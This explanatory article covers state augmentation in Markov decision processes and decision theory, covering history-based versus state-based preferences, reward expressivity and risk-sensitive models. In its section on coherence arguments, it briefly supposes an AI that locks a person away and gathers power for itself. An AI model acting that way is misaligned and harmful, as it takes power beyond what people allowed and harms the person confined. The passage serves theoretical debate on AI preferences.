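# State augmentation: whether a preference is about states or about histories depends on how the state is described

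## States, histories and preferences over each

State augmentation is a technique from control theory and decision theory in which a modeler adds facts about the past that still matter to the description of the present, so that the model can be used without looking back at the history. Engineers use it to make systems easier to predict and steer, but it also works on preferences. For example, if a man wants to repay a favor Maria did for him last year, and the description of today includes "owes Maria a favor", then his preference about the past becomes a preference about the present state.

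Decision theorists often distinguish preferences about states (how things are at one time) from preferences about histories (how things came to be that way). Some well-known arguments about how a rational agent must behave work only if the agent's preferences are about states. State augmentation makes this distinction hard to draw, because a modeler can reclassify a preference by describing the state differently, without changing anything the agent wants or does.

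### The vocabulary

Most work on the subject uses the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in surroundings it only partly controls. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of such models, defines a state as a description of the system at a point in time. Its example is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a lab. Six features describe the robot's world: its location (five possibilities), the tidiness of the lab (five levels), and four yes-or-no matters such as whether mail is waiting. This gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states. An action is something the agent does that may change the state, such as moving to the next room or picking up the mail. For every state s and action a, the model specifies the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. The last component is a reward, a number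 that scores each state or step.

A history is the sequence of states and actions so far, and a trajectory is the whole sequence from start to end. Boutilier and colleagues use the two words interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish them because an agent in the middle of a task has one history and many possible trajectories. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each state or, in the general case, for each history.

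The name "Markov" refers to a condition on the probabilities. Given the present state and action, nothing earlier makes any difference to what comes next:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

A process that meets this condition has Markov dynamics, and whether it does depends on what the modeler includes in the state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on agents that learn from rewards, treat the condition as a restriction on the state and not on the process. In one of their examples, the state of a robot arm consists of its joint angles and velocities. If an engineer recorded only the angles, an arm at rest and an arm swinging through the same position would have the same state. To predict where the arm would be a moment later, she would also need to know where it had just been.

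### Two doors and two rooms

Suppose an agent enters a building by a front door or a side door. Both doors lead into the same hall, and from the hall the agent goes into room A or room B. It wants A if it came in by the front door and B if it came in by the side door. Neither room changes depending on which door the agent used.

If the state is only the room the agent is in, two different histories lead to the same state, the hall. There the agent ranks A above B after one history and B above A after the other. Its preference is history-based because the present state alone doesn't determine it.

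If the state also includes which door the agent used, the hall becomes two states, "hall, by the front door" and "hall, by the side door". Each has a single ranking of what to do next, so the preference is now state-based. The table gives a utility of 1 to the trajectories the agent likes and 0 to the others.

| Trajectory | Final state: room only | Final state: room and door | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
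| Front door, then room A | A | A, front | 1 |
| Front door, then room B | B | B, front | 0 |
| Side door, then room A | A | A, side | 0 |
| Side door, then room B | B | B, side | 1 |

If the state records only the room, room A would need to be worth both 1 and 0, but adding the door to the state gives each final state a single value.

### Three things called "state"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "state", which sometimes means the complete physical condition of the world at a moment, down to the last particle. Physicists call this the microstate. In the two-door case, it would include the agent's location, the mud on the doormat and the wear on the hinges.

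In a Markov decision process, a state is whatever the modeler has decided to track. Boutilier and colleagues point out that more detail often improves predictions but requires a larger set of states and more computation. "Room only" and "room and door" are both states in this sense, and both contain far less detail than a microstate.

An agent may not remember everything its preferences depend on. Boutilier and colleagues judge an agent by the system trajectory, which is what really happened, but they let its policy depend only on the observable history, which is what the agent has seen and done. For example, an agent may want room B because it came in by the side door, but if it has forgotten which door it used, it will sometimes choose the wrong room by its own standards. More recent work keeps memory explicitly separate. In *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover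 Decision Processes* (2026), a controller's memory stores information for the controller to use, while the next state of the environment and the reward depend only on the environment's state and the action. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the agent's own memory the "agent state" and proposes a method that adjusts this memory and the policy together to earn more reward.

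Sutton and Barto are less strict about what counts as a state. They allow it to include memories of past sensations, or even to be entirely mental, as when an agent is unsure where an object is. That freedom is sensible when designing a learning system, but if we ask whether a preference is "really" about the present, it matters a good deal whether the door is a fact about the building, an entry in a model or something in the agent's head.

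### Markov dynamics without Markov preferences, and the reverse

A preference is Markov, relative to a given state description, if the agent's ranking of possible continuations depends on the past only through the present state. This condition is much like the one on dynamics. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state it as an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, for any trajectory τ that ends in state s and any two gambles L and M over what happens from s onward, the agent prefers τ followed by L to τ followed by M exactly when it prefers L to M.

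Markov dynamics do not guarantee that an agent's preferences depend only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh begin with a world whose dynamics are Markov and add only the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, conditions on choices among gambles under which an agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Their example has the same structure as the two-door example: two paths lead from a starting state to a common middle state, from which the agent can go to either of two end states. The four axioms allow the agent to prefer one end state after the first path and the other after the second. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable to suppose that a state sufficient for predicting the future is also sufficient for comparing futures, but they have to add this as a further axiom. The two-door agent violates that axiom even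 though it can predict from the hall where each step will take it.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, studies a decision maker whose patience and attitude to risk depend on past consumption, for instance because he has grown used to a certain standard of living. The physical state in the model is Markov, but the state relevant to the decision maker's preferences may be his entire history.

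The two-door example can be changed to give the reverse case. Suppose the agent prefers room A whichever door it came in by, but room A opens only to visitors who signed in at the front desk. The state is still only the room the agent is in. From the hall, the action "try room A" now succeeds if the agent used the front door and fails if it used the side door, so the preference is Markov but the dynamics are not. The agent's best action still depends on the door, but only because the door determines whether it can enter room A.

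### Three kinds of utility function

A utility function puts a number on each thing an agent might prefer, and an agent facing uncertainty picks the policy with the highest expected number. What the function takes as its input varies. For a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, …, s_T, three choices are common:

- Utility over final states: U = u(s_T). Only the end counts.
- A sum of rewards over visited states: U = R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_T), often with later rewards discounted or the costs of actions subtracted.
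- Utility over trajectories: U can be any function of the whole sequence.

The office robot example shows how the first two differ. Boutilier and colleagues give the robot a reward of 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none. On one trajectory of six states, mail arrives after the first state and the robot delivers it just before the last, for a total of 20. If each action other than staying put subtracts 1, the total falls to 16. A utility over final states would not count the first state or the actions, so it would give this trajectory the same score as one in which the mail had waited all day before being delivered.

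Each kind of utility function can also express everything that a more restrictive kind can. An agent that cares only about the final state has rewards that are zero until the end, and a sum of rewards is one function of the trajectory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work out which conditions on an agent's preferences allow each simplification. If the preferences satisfy only the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the utility function needs a separate number for every trajectory. If they are also memoryless, two numbers for each transition t (a state, an action and the next state) are enough: a reward r(t), and a positive multiplier m(t) on the utility of everything that follows. The utility of t followed by a trajectory τ is then r(t) + m(t)U(τ). A stronger axiom removes the multiplier, so utility is a sum of rewards. An even stronger axiom makes the agent indifferent to its path, so utility is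 a number for the end state minus a number for the start state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) contains a closely related theorem, based on five axioms, in which the multiplier is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from one transition to the next.

If the state is just the room, neither a utility over final states nor a sum of rewards can represent the two-door agent's preferences. A utility over final states would need u(A) > u(B) for the front door and u(B) > u(A) for the side door. A sum of rewards leads to the same contradiction between R(A) and R(B), because the rewards for being outside and in the hall appear in both totals and cancel. A utility over trajectories can represent these preferences.

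### Why the difference matters

The distinction matters to an argument about what rational agents, and advanced AI systems in particular, must be like. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, asks why anyone should expect an agent to have a utility function. He answers that an agent whose choices fit no consistent utility function will follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another strategy it could have followed. He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom. He is back to mushroom and has one penny less.

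The diner loses only if his preferences concern the slice he ends up with. Byrnes (2025) objects in *Foom & Doom 2* that the argument therefore begs the question. His counterexample is a customer who does not care about pizza but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, and who has bought entertainment for his penny. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. No one thinks the airline has tricked her. If preferences over histories are unrestricted, any behavior maximizes some utility function, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out.

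Yudkowsky partly specifies the objects of preference. In a hospital example, he stipulates that the administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. He also considers someone who values the feeling of certainty while waiting for a gamble to resolve, which is a preference about something that happens before the outcome. He grants that valuing this feeling is not mathematically improper, but says that it does not fit the expected-utility formalism, and he doubts that it is wise to give the feeling much weight when lives or millions of dollars are at stake.

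In 2025, people still disagreed about how much the argument assumes. Byrnes calls a preference consequentialist if it ranks courses of action by the state of the world after they end, mainly long after. He wrote that Yudkowsky seems to expect a superintelligent AI to have only preferences of that kind, at least by default. A commenter replied that this was a strawman and that Yudkowsky had not said so in any of the passages Byrnes had linked to. Byrnes then added a note to his essay saying he might have misread Yudkowsky. Another commenter argued that the relevant preferences had never been about future states. On that view, an agent has preferences over whole worlds, each with its entire course of events, and a decision determines which of them is real.

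The participants agreed on more than the tone suggests, and one of Byrnes's examples shows where they still differed. An AI that wants a certain person to end up with power might lock him away, gather power for itself and hand it over later, but this plan would not satisfy an AI that wants him to keep power throughout. Byrnes considers the second preference not really consequentialist, because it is not only about the distant future. The commenter who had complained of a strawman would still call it consequentialist, because consequences mainly determine the AI's actions. However, if the description of the final state includes whether the person ever lost power, locking him away and keeping him in power throughout lead to different final states, and an AI with preferences only about the final state could prefer one to the other.

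The disagreement is partly about what goes into a state, which none of the definitions above settles. Boutilier and colleagues say that the Markov property applies to a particular model and not to the system itself, and they say much the same of the property that lets a modeler build up value from rewards at each stage. If the state depends only on the modeler's choice of description, the two-door agent is neither state-based nor history-based until someone makes that choice, and a theorem about agents with preferences over states doesn't apply to any definite class of agents. Alternatively, there may be a reason to call one description of the present the state rather than any other, but we would then need to know what that reason is.

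## How enlarging the state turns a history-based preference into a state-based one

If a process has a fixed last step, a modeler can turn any preference about its whole history into a preference about its final state by making each state include everything that has happened so far. This creates an enormous number of states, so engineers and economists usually add only a summary of the history, such as a running total or a measure of habit.

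### The full-history construction

Take a process that runs for T steps, and call its original states the base description. The agent's utility function U may depend on the whole trajectory. The modeler replaces the state at each time t with the history up to that time:

hₜ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

When the agent takes action a and the base state becomes s′, the new state is the old history with a and s′ added at the end. The probabilities are the same as before:

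P(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ, a) = P(s′ | hₜ, a) if hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, a, s′), and 0 otherwise

The new process is Markov even if the old one was not, because its present state contains all the earlier ones. The final state h_T is the entire trajectory, so setting u(h_T) = U(h_T) defines a utility over final states.

We still need to show that the agent ranks its policies as it did before. Let π(a | hₜ) be the probability that a policy chooses action a after history hₜ. On the base description this policy may depend on the whole history. On the new states the same rule is memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the present state. Both models start with the same probabilities for s₀. If they also agree on the probability of a history hₜ, then they agree on the probability of any history one step longer, because in both models

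P(hₜ₊₁) = P(hₜ) × π(a | hₜ) × P(s′ | hₜ, a)

By induction, every complete trajectory has the same probability in both models. It also has the same utility in both, so each policy has the same expected utility and the ranking of policies is unchanged.

The new states also satisfy the Markov condition on preferences, but only trivially. In the two-door example, the agent's preference failed this condition because two histories led to the same state, the hall. In the full-history model, no two histories lead to the same state, so no preference can violate the condition. Haskell gives a formal version of this model with three parts: the set of possible histories at each time, a function that picks out the present physical state, and a function that adds the latest step.

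The same kind of proof works for smaller enlargements. Ma and Yu (2019), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may be random and may depend on the next state. Modelers often replace such a reward with its average, which preserves the expected total reward but can hide the chance of a very low total. Ma and Yu instead let each state in the enlarged process record the latest transition and its reward. They match every path in the original process with a path in the enlarged one and show by induction that the two are equally probable, so the enlarged process preserves the full distribution of total reward.

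### Spreading the utility over the steps

Many methods need a reward at each step, whereas the construction above puts all the utility at the end. To spread it out, the modeler assigns any number V(h) to each unfinished history and sets V(h_T) = U(h_T) for complete ones. The reward for a step is the change in V. When we add up the rewards, everything in between cancels:

[V(h₁) − V(h₀)] + [V(h₂) − V(h₁)] + … + [V(h_T) − V(h_T₋₁)] = U(h_T) − V(h₀)

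The agent has no control over where it starts, so subtracting V(h₀) does not affect its ranking of policies.

For the two-door agent, let V be 0 outside the building and ½ in the hall. The agent earns ½ for reaching the hall and then gains or loses another ½ depending on the room it enters.

| Trajectory | Reward for reaching the hall | Reward for entering the room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door, then room A | ½ | ½ | 1 |
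| Front door, then room B | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| Side door, then room A | ½ | −½ | 0 |
| Side door, then room B | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Entering room A is worth ½ after one door and −½ after the other, which was impossible when room A was a single state.

### What stays the same and what changes

In the two-door example, the model grows from four states (outside, the hall and two rooms) to seven, because the hall and each room now count as two states. The building, the available actions and the agent's preferences do not change.

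However, enlarging the state changes which policies count as memoryless. Suppose a coin toss decides which door the agent must use. If the state is only the room, a memoryless policy must behave the same way in the hall regardless of which door the agent used, so its expected utility is ½ whichever room it favors. The policy "room A after the front door, room B after the side door" has an expected utility of 1. Both models contain this policy, but it is history-dependent in the smaller model and memoryless in the larger one.

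Enlarging the state changes the size of the problem most of all. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible action sequences, without counting the different ways its surroundings might respond. The full-history model needs a separate final state for each sequence. By contrast, adding a single yes-or-no memory only doubles the number of states. The office robot's 400 states would become 800 if the modeler recorded whether it had visited the lab that day.

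Adding one fact to the state is often enough to turn a history-based preference into a state-based one. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state leaves out earlier requests, the robot may learn to make coffee all the time or never to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. Adding a variable that records whether a request is outstanding fixes this. Gaon and Brafman also define the general case, in which the reward can be any function of the history, but they consider it too complex for practical use. They concentrate on rewards that a machine with finitely many internal states can track.

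The extra states matter for dynamic programming, the standard method for finding an optimal policy. It works backward, finding the best way to finish from each late state and then using those results for earlier states. In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas (2019) gives the example of a machine that must perform operations A, B, C and D, with B after A and D after C. The cost of each switch depends on the operation just done and the one that comes next. The minimum cost of finishing is 5 after A then C, but 3 after C then A. A state that listed only the completed operations would therefore have no single minimum cost of finishing, and Bertsekas treats AC and CA as different states.

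His diagram of the problem records the complete order of operations, which is more than the method needs. Whether the machine has done A, C, B or C, A, B, it has just finished B and has only D left, so the remaining cost is the same and the two histories could share a state.

### When there is no last step

A process that never ends has no final state to which the modeler can assign the utility. The modeler can still use histories as states, and the dynamics are still Markov, but the utility has to come from an infinite sum of rewards, which may not have a value. For example, if an agent gains 1 and loses 1 on alternate steps, its running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

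Discounting prevents this if the rewards are bounded. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its full value, where γ is less than 1. The rewards from step t onward can then add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the total can be as high as 10, but everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003. A long enough history therefore almost determines the total, and a finite model is a good approximation. But discounting also assumes that the agent cares less about later rewards, which would misdescribe someone who cares as much about a distant year as about this one.

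Some goals need no discounting. For example, if an agent wants to visit a certain room at least once, the modeler can add to the state a record of whether the agent has visited it, and give a reward of 1 for the first visit.

The goal of visiting the room infinitely often is different, because no finite history determines whether the agent will succeed. Even an agent that has visited a million times may never return. Suppose the agent can always go to the room or stay away, and some set of rewards adds up to 1 if it visits infinitely often and to 0 otherwise. If the agent stays away for long enough, its running total must fall below ⅓, since staying away forever would bring the total to 0. Let it then visit once, stay away until the total is below ⅓ again, and repeat this forever. It visits the room infinitely often, so its total should approach 1, but the total falls below ⅓ infinitely often,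 which is a contradiction. The argument holds even if each reward depends on the entire history so far, so adding memory to the state cannot help. A utility function over infinite trajectories can still represent the goal.

Even when a goal does break down into rewards, choosing one step at a time can fail. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give an example in which an agent can either wait or collect a reward of 1 and stop. Later rewards are discounted, but the agent only wants its total to be above zero. Waiting any finite number of times does no harm, because the agent can still collect the reward afterward, but if it always waits, it gets nothing. Their guarantees for endless processes therefore require that utility change at most in proportion to the change in the total. They leave open whether a weaker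 condition would be enough.

### Time lags

Engineers also enlarge the state for prediction problems that don't involve preferences. In a slow shower, for example, the water's temperature depends on where the tap was a few seconds ago, so a person who responds only to the present temperature will turn the tap too far.

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s for systems whose next state depends on the present state and action. Suppose instead that the next state also depends on the previous one:

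xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The modeler adds a variable yₜ that stores xₜ₋₁. The pair (xₜ, yₜ) then has everything needed to predict the next pair:

(xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) = (f(xₜ, yₜ, aₜ), xₜ)

Bertsekas covers this technique in the second lecture of MIT's *6.231 Dynamic Programming*, right after the general algorithm.

Delays are common in real control systems. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which measurements arrive late and actions take effect late, so the dynamics are no longer Markov. When actions are delayed, the modeler can make the dynamics Markov again by adding to the state every action that has not yet taken effect. With four possible actions and a delay of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of pending actions, so the model may need 1,024 times as many states.

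### Running totals

People who care about risk often have preferences that depend on how they have done so far. A gambler who needs $100 by the end of the night may refuse a risky bet when he has $100 and accept the same bet when he has $60. If the state describes only the current game, his preference is history-based. Adding the amount of money he has to the state makes the preference state-based.

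Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, apply this idea to a decision maker who wants to keep costs down in bad cases. Average value-at-risk at level τ is, roughly, the average cost in the worst 1 − τ of cases, so a level of 0.95 covers the worst 5%. Their solution rests on a formula that introduces a threshold s for the total cost C:

AVaR_τ(C) = minimum over s of { s + E[max(C − s, 0)] / (1 − τ) }

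For any fixed threshold, the decision maker only has to minimize the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds it. The state needs one extra number, which is how much of the threshold is left. Without discounting, if the threshold is 100 and the first cost is 30, then 70 is left, and all that matters from then on is how far the total of later costs exceeds 70. After solving this problem for every starting threshold, the modeler chooses the best one.

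This enlargement preserves less than the full-history construction. Bäuerle and Ott note that some history-dependent policies cannot be expressed in terms of the state and the remaining threshold, such as one that responds differently to a cost of 10 followed by 20 than to a cost of 20 followed by 10. However, they prove by induction that none of the lost policies does better than the best of those that remain.

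Some attitudes to risk need no running total in the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Marthe and colleagues that, in finite processes without discounting and with no memory added to the state, dynamic programming can handle a utility of the total reward only when the utility is linear or exponential. These two work because the past affects every option in the same way. If the total is a past part p plus a future part f, a linear utility adds the past as a constant, and an exponential utility such as e^(p + f) = e^p × e^f multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number, so neither changes which option is best. With most other utilities, the past can change the ranking.

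Ávila Pires and colleagues call the added running total the agent's "stock". In one of their examples, an agent has to collect exactly three apples. It starts with a stock of −3, each apple adds 1, and its utility is minus the distance of the final stock from zero. Each reward is the resulting change in utility, so the first three apples earn 1 each and a fourth earns −1. If the same agent starts with a stock of −2, it will collect two apples. Without the stock, a designer might have to write a reward function and train an agent for each target. The researchers used the same method to train a single agent that could reach various chosen scores in the video game Pong.

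The number added to the state can be something other than a total. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds a target level to minimize the probability that the total reward falls short of it. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) records the highest cost so far, which suits problems where one extreme moment matters more than the sum. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that algorithms typically need more computing power with an enlarged state.

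### Stocks of habit

Economists use the same method for habits. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" that many apparent changes in taste are really changes in a person's circumstances, including the effects of past consumption. Someone who listens to a lot of music learns to appreciate it and listens even more. In their account, her tastes stay the same, but she builds up a stock of musical knowledge that makes each further hour of listening more rewarding. Adding this stock to the state lets them explain her changing behavior with fixed tastes.

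Becker and Kevin Murphy extended this approach to addiction in "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988). In a simple version of their model, a person's utility at time t depends on present consumption cₜ and on a stock Sₜ left by past consumption. Part of the stock, δ, wears off in each period:

Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Sₜ + cₜ

Suppose half the stock wears off each day. Starting from zero, a person who smokes 40 cigarettes on Monday and none on Tuesday has a stock of 20 on Wednesday, and so does someone who smokes none on Monday and 20 on Tuesday. In the model, the two have the same preferences from then on, although their histories differ.

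Stigler and Becker objected to explanations based on changing tastes because an economist can explain anything a person does by saying that she came to want it. Their own method is open to the same objection if the stock can be any function of the past. Becker and Murphy avoid the objection by specifying how the stock grows and wears off, so their model makes predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, it implies that smokers who expect cigarettes to become more expensive next year will cut down now, because smoking today would increase their desire for cigarettes when the price is higher.

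## What a fixed state description cannot express

Enlarging the state can make any preference over finite histories Markov, as adding the door did for the two-door agent. Whether a preference is Markov therefore depends on the state description, and under a fixed description some preferences are not. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to expressions in a language and preferences to what those expressions mean. In those terms, fixing the state limits the language, so it cannot express some preferences.

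### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and wants to convey it to Bob through a Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the present state, the action and possibly the next state. She cannot change the states. Bob will maximize his expected total of discounted rewards. Alice's task can take three forms:

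- A set of acceptable policies, where a policy gives one action for each state. Every policy outside the set is unacceptable.
- An ordering of policies. Alice might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

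All three can convey more than which policy is best. In a grid with a goal and a fire, Bob cannot tell from the best route to the goal alone whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the same expected total reward from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses an ordering if the totals follow that order. A single acceptable policy is usually easy to express, because Alice can reward Bob whenever he does what the policy prescribes. But Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

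### Using each action exactly once

The proof uses a small example. Bob acts once in a left state and then once in a right state, choosing action 1 or action 2 each time. He reaches the right state whatever he does in the left one. Alice wants him to use each action exactly once.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the left state, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in the right state, after any discount.

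| Policy | Acceptable? | Total with the original states | Total if the state includes the earlier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | Yes | x₁ + y₂ | 1 |
| 2, then 1 | Yes | x₂ + y₁ | 1 |
| 1, then 1 | No | x₁ + y₁ | 0 |
| 2, then 2 | No | x₂ + y₂ | 0 |

With the original states, the values of the two acceptable policies add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. Suppose Alice makes both acceptable policies worth 10. The unacceptable policies must then add up to 20, so either both are worth 10 or one is worth more than 10. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value does not help, because the two pairs still have the same average.

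This example covers all three kinds of task. A set of acceptable policies is an ordering of policies with two ranks. Each policy here produces a single trajectory, so the same sums also rule out the corresponding ordering of trajectories. Abel and colleagues add that no other discount or transition probabilities would make the task expressible.

If the state includes Bob's earlier action, the right state becomes two states whose rewards can differ. Alice can give a reward of 1 for action 2 after action 1 and for action 1 after action 2, and 0 for everything else. The last column of the table shows the totals.

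In a larger example, Bob moves around a grid and Alice wants him to keep going in one direction, whichever he likes. The state is only his position. Suppose he may start in any cell, and "always up" and "always right" are both optimal. Then up and right are both optimal actions in every cell, so a policy that goes up in some cells and right in others is also optimal. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), summarizing the same work for DeepMind, describe a similar task in which Bob must go all the way around the grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise step is correct depends on which way he was going. If the state includes his last move, Alice can reward him for keeping his direction.

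Engineers often use a finite-state device called a reward machine to supply this kind of memory. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a mining agent that reaches the marketplace earns a reward of 1 if it collected gold on the way and 1.1 if it collected platinum.

Adding memory to the state does not help with another example from Abel and colleagues, in which Bob never reaches the right-hand state but Alice accepts only the policy that would choose action 1 there. No reward can separate this policy from the one that would choose action 2, because Bob does the same things under both. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such tasks by assuming that a preference between policies comes from a preference between the histories they produce.

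### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether a Markov reward can express a task. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. A requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the test only needs to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The test runs in polynomial time.

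The researchers estimated how often tasks fail this test. For each data point they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, which allows 3⁴ = 81 policies. They varied six things, including the discount, the number of states and the randomness of the transitions. The share of tasks that could be expressed was below one in nearly all cases. It fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the two-state example, where the two acceptable policies differ in every state. These results suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived cases, but random sets of policies are not a fair sample of what people want done, so the shares don't measure how often a designer would meet it.

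Abel and Ho restate the theorem informally as a claim about every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state, a policy is just a choice of action, so Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving them all the same high reward. The 2021 theorem is only that some environments have inexpressible tasks.

### Axioms for Markov reward

Other researchers ask what a preference must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They start from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

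- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: its rankings never go in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks three gambles, some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

These axioms alone do not guarantee Markov rewards, so *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. In the simplest case, without discounting, two futures A and B are equally likely, and an extra step t will come before one of them. The agent must not care which:

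½(t, then A) + ½B ∼ ½(t, then B) + ½A

Without discounting, the step leaves the utility gap between A and B unchanged. With discounting, it multiplies the gap by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the weights become 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)). If γ(t) may be any number from zero upward, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom. If γ(t) is always 1, it is equivalent to their stronger additivity axiom, under which utility is a plain sum of rewards.

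*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) starts from preferences over "prospects", each of which pairs a state with a policy to follow from it. An axiom of dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank tomorrow's actions today as it will rank them tomorrow. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this yields a reward and a discount for each state and action. None of these axioms refers to the past, but the Markov assumption is built into the prospects. A prospect contains a state and no history, so a preference over prospects can match the two-door agent's only if the state includes the door.

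### Dependence on the past and failure to add up

A preference can be impossible to express as additive Markov reward because it depends on the past, as the two-door agent's does. But even a preference that ranks what comes next independently of the past may not be additive over time.

Suppose an agent enters a hall by the front door or the side door, then chooses between room A and room B. It prefers A in both cases, but more strongly after the front door. Room A is worth 2 after the front door and 1 after the side door, while room B is worth 0 after either. The agent can choose the better room without remembering which door it used, but no sum of rewards over the visited states gives these values, because a sum would make the gap between A and B the same after both doors.

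The failure shows up in gambles the agent faces before it enters. One gamble is an even chance of "front door, room A" or "side door, room B", and the other is an even chance of "front door, room B" or "side door, room A". Their expected utilities are 1 and ½, but an agent with additive rewards would be indifferent between them. Applying a multiplier of 2 to all rewards after the front door fixes this without any memory. Adding the door to the state also fixes it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that an agent with memoryless preferences in a Markov world has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, as long as its utilities converge.

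Combining two memoryless preferences can create a dependence on the past. In an example from Pitis, an agent works or plays each day. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. A plan's value is its total from play plus its total from work. Working forever is worth 3.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20. Playing for two days before working is worth 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it repeats the calculation every morning, it will play forever, which is worth only 1.00.

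Pitis proves that, given a few mild axioms, no Markov reward can combine such objectives in general if their discounts differ. The agent can fix this by remembering one extra number per objective, its current weight, which shrinks at the objective's own rate. After one day the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, and playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day, and Pitis also proposes a version in which their influence fades.

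### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve risk, and tasks that concern what the agent could do. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies, and find that Markov rewards can express almost none of these tasks. The full-history construction makes some of them expressible, namely those that give each trajectory a score and rank policies by their average score, at least when the process has a last step. For tasks that do not rank policies this way, remembering more of the trajectory does not help.

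With several objectives, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of plans only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the expected totals. This excludes maximizing the smaller of two totals, for example. They explain that an agent trying to balance two rewards may need to know how much of each it has already received, which suggests adding both running totals to the state. This works if the agent wants the smaller total to be high on each trajectory, but their formal definition uses the smaller of the two expected totals. Suppose one plan yields 1 unit of the first reward and none of the second, and another plan does the opposite. Each plan scores 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores ½. An agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a mix of two plans to both of the plans themselves, so adding memory to the state cannot make a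 reward express this version.

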